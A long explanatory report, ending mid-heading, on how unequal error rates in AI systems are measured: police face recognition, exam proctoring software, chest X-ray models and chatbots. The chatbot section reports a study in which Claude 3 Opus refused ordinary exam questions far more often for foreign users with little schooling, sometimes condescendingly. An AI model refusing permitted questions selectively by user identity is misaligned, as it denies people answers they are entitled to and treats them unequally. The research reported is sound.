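At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was about 137 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it was about four times as high, but the difference grew from 5 to 39 percentage points. The gap is clear (p < 0.001), but the ratio of 137 is uncertain. The rate for white people at 0.80 was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, as would be expected if a single white volunteer accounted for all of that group's false matches.

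At a match threshold of 0.80, false matches occurred in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of those for Black men, a difference that is not visible in the figures for Black people as a whole.

A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the rate of missed matches now differed between groups. The program found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A missed match may help a suspect, but it does not help the victim, or the family of a missing person the police are trying to identify.

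False matches mostly harm people who have nothing to do with the search. When the person on the security camera isn't in the database, the program may return someone else, usually of the same ethnicity and gender, and the police may visit that person.

The makeup of the list therefore also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory gave all six groups equal weight, Black women made up 37% of the people the program wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70, and white men 4%. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is right about the totals, but the error rates remain unequal. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation but 9% of the false matches, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the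 false matches.

The test was easier than police work because the volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly taken from the front, and because the real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives the program many more chances to find a lookalike. That database also has a different mix of people. The percentages in the table are good evidence that the program treats people unequally, but they don't show how often a police force's own searches go wrong.

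### What the police and the government did

The police had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads.

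Many of the results lost in that fall may have been false matches, in which case the police lost little of value. Or blurred security-camera pictures may score so much lower than the laboratory's portraits that the higher threshold also removed many correct matches. Checking how many of the earlier matches were correct would have helped to show which explanation was right.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says in its summary that the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range with the large gaps. The Home Office describes these gaps in the summary as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

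The data protection regulator had not been told either. A deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* cites NIST records showing that Cognitec's newer versions do clearly better on West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most false matches.

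The Home Office relied on human checks to catch the program's mistakes. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at every potential match and find other evidence before acting on it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that this did not always happen. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied on one too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Operators had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures that showed several faces. CaraComp gives the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026 as 291,341 searches, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage does not measure how many of the matches were correct.

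As of November 2025, the police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a program matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A case like this combines a poor picture, a wrong match and officers who lacked other evidence, so it cannot show how much the program's unequal error rates contributed to the arrest.

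There were also concerns about live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new watchdog and a requirement that police technology be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race.

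It also said that a replacement for the Cognitec program would be available to police forces from 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm, from the French company Idemia, "highly accurate and without bias". The evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and photographs. Within one range of thresholds, Idemia's algorithm found everybody who was in the database and returned nobody who wasn't, a large improvement over the Cognitec program on the same test.

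Outside that range, gaps reappeared. At a much stricter threshold, for instance, the program found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. The laboratory notes that picture quality can change the scores and that the police may have to adjust the threshold. The safe range for good portraits may therefore not be safe for pictures from a security camera.

A perfect score on 401 people also doesn't rule out rare failures. The test included 60 Black women. If the program confused 5% of all Black women with somebody else, a random sample of 60 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including none of them. A test on more people, with the kind of pictures that police officers submit, would give a better idea of how the new program will perform.

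## One student's complaint about exam software in Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, took her exams at home in 2020–21 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Her university, Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, supervised them with Proctorio, a program that watches students through their webcams. Before showing the questions, the program used face detection to check that the webcam picture contained a face, without checking whose face it was.

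Pocornie said that the software often failed to find her face and displayed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It also shut her out during exams, so she had to log in again. It worked when she shone a lamp on her face.

She took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that judges discrimination cases. Its rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages. The Institute had to decide how far research on dark-skinned people in general could support a claim about one student.

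### A presumption of discrimination

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study that the Institute commissioned, explains that in law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, such as race, without objective justification. A university that makes everyone use the same exam program can discriminate in this way if the program works less well on dark skin.

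Students usually can't inspect the software. *The burden of proof in EU anti-discrimination law* (2026) argues that the right to equal treatment would have little practical effect if victims had to prove their whole case themselves. Under EU law, the person complaining therefore only has to present facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side then has to prove that it did not discriminate, and loses if it can't.

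In an interim ruling of December 2022 (number 2022-146), the Institute decided that Pocornie had presented enough evidence for a presumption of algorithmic discrimination. Its press release, republished in translation by PONT Data&Privacy as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives the reasons. Academic research showed that face detection generally works less well for people with darker skin. The Institute accepted this general evidence because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the program and because the EU's Court of Justice had allowed general data in similar cases. She and the university also agreed that the software had inconvenienced her several times.

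Together, the research and Pocornie's trouble logging in shifted the burden of proof to VU. Neither would have been enough alone, because the research did not show that anything had happened to Pocornie, and her trouble logging in did not by itself point to skin colour. The Institute said this was the first time anyone had made algorithmic discrimination plausible.

VU had answered that Proctorio denied any bias and that an outside company had checked the software. The Institute could not assess that audit because it was not public. In September 2022, the education minister had already told parliament that VU relied on a confidential study from the vendor, according to the official record, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)* (2022).

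VU also said its log data showed no exceptional trouble with logins or restarts. The Institute found these data incomplete. Erasmus Magazine, a university news outlet in Rotterdam, reported that VU had not disclosed other students' average login time. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether Pocornie's logins had been unusually slow. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

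### The final ruling

VU responded with a statistical report by one of its professors, according to *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), a newsletter from the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom. The university said its login data showed that Pocornie had not had significantly more trouble than other students taking the same exam.

In its final ruling of October 2023 (number 2023-111), the Institute accepted that the student had not had more problems than others and that her skin colour had not caused the problems she did have. One login had taken longer than usual, and she had needed to restart an exam. The Institute blamed other things, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023).

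According to the records described in Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie took 15 exams and got into each within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes. During that delay, she was in a support chat with a Proctorio agent. The company says she identified her glasses as the problem in the chat and got in after adjusting or removing them.

The Institute did not blame VU for failing to test the software for bias before using it. It accepted that the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. NL Times reported that Hans de Zwart of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation that supported Pocornie, had suggested having a person check students over a video connection instead. Under Dutch law, the availability of a less harmful method matters when a disadvantage has to be justified, but the Institute found no disadvantage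 in Pocornie's case for VU to justify.

VU did lose on one point, its handling of her complaint. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*, the student ombudsman would not take up the complaint and should have sent her to the right authority. She had to approach several bodies, and the university took seven months to deal with the complaint. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. Under Dutch equal-treatment law, the duty not to discriminate includes handling discrimination complaints carefully, so the finding didn't depend on how well the software worked.

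In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises to Pocornie and promises a review of the complaints procedure. The university describes the failure as a lack of care and does not call it discrimination.

### What the Institute left undecided

Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the ruling showed "how difficult it is to legally prove that an algorithm discriminates". Bits of Freedom had analysed the professor's report at the Center's request and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. It also criticised the Institute for looking only at Pocornie's case and not at how the software worked in general.

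VU could have rebutted the presumption by showing either that Proctorio worked equally well for everyone or that Pocornie had not suffered from any fault it had. The Institute accepted the second argument, which is enough to decide a single complaint. Weerts notes that a system's accuracy across a group does not establish its reliability in an individual case. Likewise, one student's record can't show whether the program worked equally well for Black students in general. The Institute acknowledged that Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations.

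The critics are right that the general question went unanswered. Whether the Institute decided Pocornie's own complaint correctly depends on how much her login records could show.

### Fifteen logins

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program fails in 5% of logins by light-skinned students and 10% of logins by dark-skinned students, and that each login is independent of the others. The chance that a dark-skinned student has exactly one failure in 15 exams is:

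15 × 0.10 × 0.90¹⁴ = 34%

For a light-skinned student the chance is 37%. A record with one failure is therefore almost as likely if the program fails twice as often for that student's group as if it treats everyone alike. An evaluator would need about 430 logins from each group to detect the difference reliably, and more in practice because the same student's logins tend to have similar results. A large university could collect that many logins, but it would also need to know its students' skin tones.

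Pocornie could also have had more failures than Proctorio reported. The company found no support chats for the other 14 exams and concluded that she had passed each check in "two or less attempts". She could have failed the first attempt in all 14 and passed the second within a minute. Entry times also don't cover interruptions later in an exam, which were part of her complaint. VU did examine restarts, so its evidence was broader than the figures Proctorio published.

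The lamp is a more serious problem for the comparison. Pocornie said that she had to take her exams with a light in her face and that her white fellow students did not. If the lamp was on when she logged in, a normal login time shows only that the program worked with the lamp, and comparing it with the times of students who needed no lamp leaves out her extra effort.

None of this proves that the program failed because of her skin. The records are reasonable evidence that she did not face long delays at most logins, and a two-minute delay is short, but they don't do much to show that the software worked as well for her as for a white student in the same room.

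### Glasses, light and skin tone together

A failure can have more than one cause. Detection software typically relies on scores and a threshold, as matching software does. Suppose the threshold is 50, and two students sit in the same light with the same webcam and the same glasses:

| | Score without glasses | Score with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned student | 80 | 60 |
| Dark-skinned student | 65 | 45 |

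The program finds the light-skinned student with or without glasses, but it finds the dark-skinned student only without them. Both the glasses and skin tone are causes, since removing the glasses solves the problem and the light-skinned student has no problem wearing the same pair. If Pocornie got in after adjusting her glasses, then the glasses mattered, but her skin tone may also have contributed.

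The same reasoning applies to lighting. Proctorio says its detection depends on lighting for all users, "no matter their skin color". But underexposure hides more detail in dark skin, so lighting may be part of how skin color affects detection rather than a separate cause.

A poor internet connection is a better alternative explanation, at least for the restart, because a dropped connection can interrupt an exam whatever the student looks like. It does not as easily explain the message "room too dark".

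A simple experiment could have separated these causes. Pocornie and several lighter-skinned students could have logged in repeatedly from the same desk, with and without glasses and with the lamp on and off. If the program had detected everyone's face equally often under each condition, VU would have had a much stronger defence than login times from different homes.

### Independent tests of Proctorio

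Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher in the United States, had tested Proctorio's face detection in 2021. According to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, Satheesan found file names in the code of the company's browser extension that were identical to those of face detection models in OpenCV, a free software library. The extension's detectors and the OpenCV models performed identically on the same faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted reproduced the analysis.

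Satheesan then ran the models on pictures of nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection labelled by race and ethnicity. The models failed to detect faces in 57% of the pictures labelled as including Black faces and 40% of those labelled as including white faces. For the other groups, the rate ranged from 33% for Latino faces to 41% for Middle Eastern faces.

These rates are far too high to describe real exams, because a program that missed two in five white students would be unusable. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons, partly hidden faces and edited pictures, and no webcam images. That could explain why the models did badly on every group. It would explain the gap between Black and white faces only if the pictures of Black people were harder for some other reason, and Proctorio gives no evidence that they were. Still, the models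 did worse on white faces than on Southeast Asian or Indian ones (35%), so skin tone can't be the only factor.

Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test shortly before the final ruling, after Proctorio refused to show it the audit. RTL found that the software detected Black faces significantly less well than others, and several academics who reviewed the results agreed, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Proctorio again objected that none of the pictures came from a webcam.

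A study of real exams avoids that objection. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues found that exam software flagged women with the darkest skin for possible cheating far more often than other students. This is evidence about similar software, but it concerns flags during exams, not failed logins to Proctorio. Someone could settle the matter by running Proctorio's own program on webcam pictures of people with different skin tones, taken under the same range of conditions, and publishing the results.

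### Claims against Uber Eats and Intuit

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in the UK, lost access to the company's app in 2021 after failed face checks. Unlike Pocornie's exam software, Uber's check compared a new selfie with a stored photograph to confirm his identity. He brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a couriers' union. Uber denied that automated face verification was why he lost access. In March 2024 the Commission announced that he had received a financial settlement, so the tribunal never decided whether the software worked less well for him because of his race.

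The harm in Manjang's case was easier to establish than in Pocornie's, because he had lost his work. But the cause was disputed, and the case was settled without a public finding on it.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and its video interview supplier, HireVue, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. The complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in the interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue denied the allegations and said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment. The complaint asked the agencies to investigate and is not a finding against either company.

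Part of her claim can be assessed without statistics about groups. US disability law generally requires employers to provide reasonable adjustments, and letters or e-mails can show whether she asked for captions and what Intuit replied. The allegation that automated speech recognition put her at a disadvantage is harder to prove, because it requires evidence that the software was used, that it made more errors for her and that those errors affected Intuit's decision.

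## Chest X-ray software: missed disease in underserved patients

A chest X-ray program gives an image a score for each of about a dozen findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Many programs also have a "no finding" label for images that show none of them. A hospital short of radiologists could use that label to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first. If the program labeled a sick patient's X-ray "no finding," that patient would wait longer for care.

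Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, reported that models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Other researchers replied that the data could not show whether the models were biased.

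### The original finding

The team used three public collections: MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, with 223,648 from Stanford; and ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained the same type of neural network on each collection and on all three combined, then tested each network on other patients from the same source. In this study, only the Boston data included patients' race and insurance.

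The main measure was the underdiagnosis rate:

underdiagnosis rate = diseased images labelled "no finding" / all diseased images

The papers in this dispute also call it the false positive rate for "no finding", because the model has applied that label wrongly.

Women and younger patients had the highest rates of missed disease in the Boston, Stanford and combined data. Patients who belonged to two underserved groups often had even higher rates. In Boston, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In the NIH data, the highest rates were instead among men and people over 80. But that collection had few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with an illness its researchers are studying.

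The paper presents each group's rate in charts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a similar model. In the Boston data, the model's underdiagnosis rate was 25% for Black patients, 19% for white patients and 17% for Asian patients. It was 21% for women and 19% for men. The gaps are larger when sex and race are combined. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, a 2025 study, found a gap of 26 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served combinations in Boston and 12 points at Stanford.

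Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, meaning healthy patients labelled as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this ruled out general inaccuracy, which would have increased both kinds of error. They concluded that the models were selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy. But a single decision threshold can produce the same pattern when one group's scores are higher overall, as in the face recognition example.

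### The objections

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointed out that the groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. In the Stanford data, 7% of images of white women over 40 were labeled "no finding", compared with 21% of images of Black women under 40. A model can learn that young people's X-rays are more often clear and give them higher "no finding" scores. It will then miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms among them if the same threshold is used for everybody.

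The groups may also differ in which patients the data include. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the Boston data recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lacked this information. If doctors admit members of one group only when they are extremely ill, their disease will be easier to see on an X-ray, and the model will seem to work better for that group than it does for the group's less ill members. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that evaluators must account for such factors before attributing a gap to group membership.

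The labels were another problem. Software had extracted the diagnoses from doctors' written reports, and nobody had re-examined all the images for the research. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own judgments, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was 0.76. (F1 combines the share of the software's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.) Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for every group, and that the doctors might have missed more disease in some groups.

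### How wrong labels create or hide a gap

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 patients, 50 of them sick. The labels and the program are right about everyone in group A, so the program's measured error rates there are zero. The table shows three things that could happen in group B.

| Labels in group B | Program in group B | Sick patients really missed | Measured underdiagnosis | Measured false alarms |
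|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy patients labelled sick | Always right | 0 of 50 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 40 |
| 10 sick patients labelled healthy | Always right | 0 of 50 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| 10 sick patients labelled healthy | Misses the same 10 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

The labelling software could cause the error in the top row by misreading "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia. A perfect program then appears to miss disease in group B. In the other two rows, doctors have overlooked disease, and a perfect program scores worse than one that repeats their mistakes.

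Bernhardt and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that a fair model could show a gap on these data and an unfair one might show none. They are right, but the direction of the gap matters. If doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients, a perfect model would have shown more false alarms for them. The 2021 study found more missed disease and fewer false alarms. Overlooked disease therefore cannot explain that result if the models were accurate, and it may have made the real gap look smaller. Misread reports could explain the result, but only if the software that read them had wrongly added diseases more often for the underserved groups.

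Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the original argument. Anyone who blames biased labels in the training data must also distrust the test labels, because the original team split the images between training and testing at random. This is a good objection to that explanation, but it does not apply to causes that don't involve wrong labels, such as having too few images of a group.

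The original researchers published a reply. *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in the magazine The Pathologist, reports that they agreed with several points, including those about disease frequency and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contained biases that developers must address before doctors use such models. They had already argued in the 2021 paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because patients whose disease the model misses are still worse off. This is a reason to care about the gap even though it doesn't show what causes it.

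### Matching patients on age and disease

Glocker and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the critical reply, tested how much of the gap came from differences between the patients. Their 2023 journal article used images of white, Asian and Black patients from Stanford and Boston. At Stanford, the Black patients were 56 years old on average, and the white patients were 64.

The researchers resampled the test set without changing the model. They drew images at random from the original test set, some more than once, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease frequency. They looked at the "no finding" label and at pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

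| Error and hospital | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labelled "no finding", Stanford | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disease labelled "no finding", Boston | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Stanford | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Matched | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Boston | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
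| | Matched | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Matching removed the "no finding" gap between Black and white patients at Stanford and reduced it from 6 points to 1 in Boston. It hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion.

Much of the "no finding" gap therefore seems to come from differences in the makeup of the groups. The model may still have served some patients badly. If it misses more disease in young patients, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, then it will miss disease more often in Black patients. The remedy would be to make the model work better for young people. Matching the racial groups on age cannot show whether the model was fair to young patients, because it removes age from the comparison.

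Black patients in the matched Boston data had more missed pleural effusions than white patients but fewer false alarms (16%, against 22%), so the threshold could account for the difference in missed cases. At Stanford the model also seemed to be worse at telling Black patients with an effusion from those without one. The AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. But in the original test set it was 0.86 for both. The Stanford test set had images from only 879 Black patients, and resampling can count the same image several times, so a few unusual cases may have produced the difference in AUC.

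Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps stayed almost the same, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients rather than the training data. This evidence is limited because the two training sets had a lot in common. More than three-quarters of the images in each came from white patients, and both sets were labelled with the same kind of software. The researchers also acknowledge that resampling cannot correct wrong labels.

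### Ranking and thresholds in newer models

These studies tested one or two types of neural network. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) covers 117 chest X-ray models, each built to detect one of 13 findings. The models used nine publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers compared racial groups only within the same hospital. Most of the Black patients in their test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so combining the data would have partly measured differences between the two hospitals.

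None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. False alarm rates, however, differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. The researchers found the same pattern in 299 other models, including some whose encoders they had trained on racially balanced data.

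This is good evidence that the shared threshold causes much of the difference in errors, but weaker evidence that the models rank every group's images equally well. Only 515 of the Stanford test patients were Black, so the tests could have missed a modest difference. The AUC is also only as reliable as the labels.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before paying for a new model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate thresholds because a small group has too few patients to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies when race, sex and age are combined, and equalising missed disease can make false alarms less equal. Race is also a crude basis for a threshold. Paul Yi's team at the University of Maryland found differences in underdiagnosis within every broad racial category, including white, according to the Radiological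 Society of North America.

Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. A hospital can use this method without knowing patients' race.

### A vision-language model and three radiologists

Many recent programs are foundation models, which developers train on a very large dataset and then adapt to many tasks. According to RSNA, Glocker's team tested one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, reports that, compared with the average across groups, the model's performance on the Stanford images was 7% to 8% lower for women on "no finding" and about 11% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion.

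Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model learned from Boston X-rays and their accompanying reports, without being given a list of diagnoses. To check for pneumonia, it compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the better fit.

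The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. Its overall accuracy was similar to or better than theirs for three conditions, with an AUC of 0.94 for pleural effusion. But CheXzero's rates of missed disease differed more than the radiologists' did between men and women, older and younger patients, and Black and white patients.

This comparison avoids two of the objections to the 2021 study. Radiologists had labelled these images directly, so no software had to interpret their reports. CheXzero and the three radiologists were also tested on the same patients. If one group's disease had been harder to see, the radiologists should have missed more of it too.

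However, the test was small. About 5% of the full Stanford collection comes from Black patients. At that rate, the 666 images would include about 36 from Black patients, and only some of those would show a given disease. Yang and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are hardly plausible with so few patients. Such values would make sense if the statistical test compared the 1,000 random resamples that the team drew from the same images. Drawing more resamples lowers such a p-value without adding any patients. Radiologists also produced the answer key, and they may make the same mistakes as the three readers.

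On larger datasets, the gaps were widest between age groups. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In a Spanish collection, the gap in missed findings between these age groups exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. It reached 100 points for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck), but only 163 images showed one. These larger tests did not match the groups on disease frequency, which differed significantly between groups in the Boston data.

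Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero's ability to detect demographic traits contributes to the gaps. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal representations of the images could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The three radiologists did little better than chance at judging race from the same X-rays.

Glocker and colleagues had shown why this is weak evidence about the cause. They ran the same kind of test on a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which had learned nothing about the link between race and illness. It could identify patients' race about as well as a network trained to detect disease. A model's representation can therefore contain information about race that doesn't affect its diagnoses.

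Developers have reduced some of the gaps. When Yang and colleagues included the patient's sex, race or age in the sentences they gave CheXzero, the gaps shrank for "no finding" and lung opacity, but not for pneumonia. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, training first on computer-generated X-rays made the model more accurate overall and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 26 to 21 points in Boston and from 12 to 10 at Stanford.

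Some of the newest systems have more parts that can go wrong, because a language model calls several X-ray tools before it answers. *DUCX* (2026) divides the gap between groups in these systems into parts that come from exposure to the tools, from switching between them and from the language model's reasoning.

Other new systems answer questions about an X-ray in ordinary sentences. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five of these on 6,048 questions. They gave every combination of sex and age band the same number of images with and without each finding, so differences in disease frequency could not create a gap between groups. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, missed all 432 collapsed lungs, 216 in women and 216 in men, although they explained their answers in fluent medical language.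 An audit that reported only the difference between the sexes would have found no gap.

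## Chatbots: the same question from a different person or in another language

An evaluator can send a chatbot the same request twice and change only the apparent identity, voice or language of the person making it. This is a same-input test. Researchers who study X-ray software cannot run such a test on race, because the same lungs cannot belong to patients of two races. They have to compare different people and then argue about how those people differed.

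Long before today's chatbots, social scientists were testing whether a person's name affects how they are treated. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 experiment in which two economists sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names had a 50% higher callback rate than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

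The method comes closer than any other to isolating the system's contribution, because any difference in the replies must come from the system's reaction to the change or from chance. Most chatbots answer the same request differently each time, so an evaluator needs many repetitions to tell the two apart. Like any test with fixed questions, the method misses problems with the way a group phrases its own requests, so the group may still get worse service even when the test finds no difference.

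### Biographies in front of exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three chatbots multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions included 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.

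One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who lives in a Russian village, fishes, repairs old cars and writes broken English. These two differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which trait caused a gap in correct answers between them. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in level of education, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table gives the share of correct answers for these pairs.

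| Model and test | No biography | American, well educated | American, little schooling | Iranian, well educated | Iranian, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
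| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

These biographies made little difference to GPT-4. With a different set, its science score fell by 2 to 3 points for users with little schooling, whether American, Iranian or Chinese. Little schooling lowered Claude's science score by 2 points for the American user and by 26 points for the Iranian.

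Llama's science score fell by 12 to 23 points with each of the four biographies, and the model did worse for the well-educated American than for the American with little schooling. Adding irrelevant text seems to have disrupted the model, whoever the text described. Comparing results with and without a biography mixes this disruption with bias, so it is better to compare two similar biographies.

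The scores count a refusal as a failure to give the right answer, and Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.0% from Americans with little schooling and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions and Llama fewer than 2%, whoever was asking. One science question was which type of bomb releases far more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when there was no biography but refused to discuss the subject with a Russian user with little schooling. The researchers also read the refusals and judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

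Some of the replies suggest a flaw in the set-up. Asked about investing, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It seems to have played the person in the biography instead of treating the biography as a description of the user. Real users also rarely begin a science question with a paragraph about their lives. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their machine-written biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. But a chatbot that remembers details from earlier conversations may receive much the same information about its users.

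The researchers suspect the cause is the stage of training where people rate a model's answers. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn not to answer when an answer might mislead someone. The study did not test either explanation.

MIT News publicised the findings again in February 2026, but they concern three models from 2024 that are now out of date, so they are not evidence of what users get today. They do show that a chatbot can fail to give one kind of user an answer that it gives to others. The test would be easy to repeat on current models, since both sets of questions are public and the paper prints examples of the biographies.

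### Names in ChatGPT conversations

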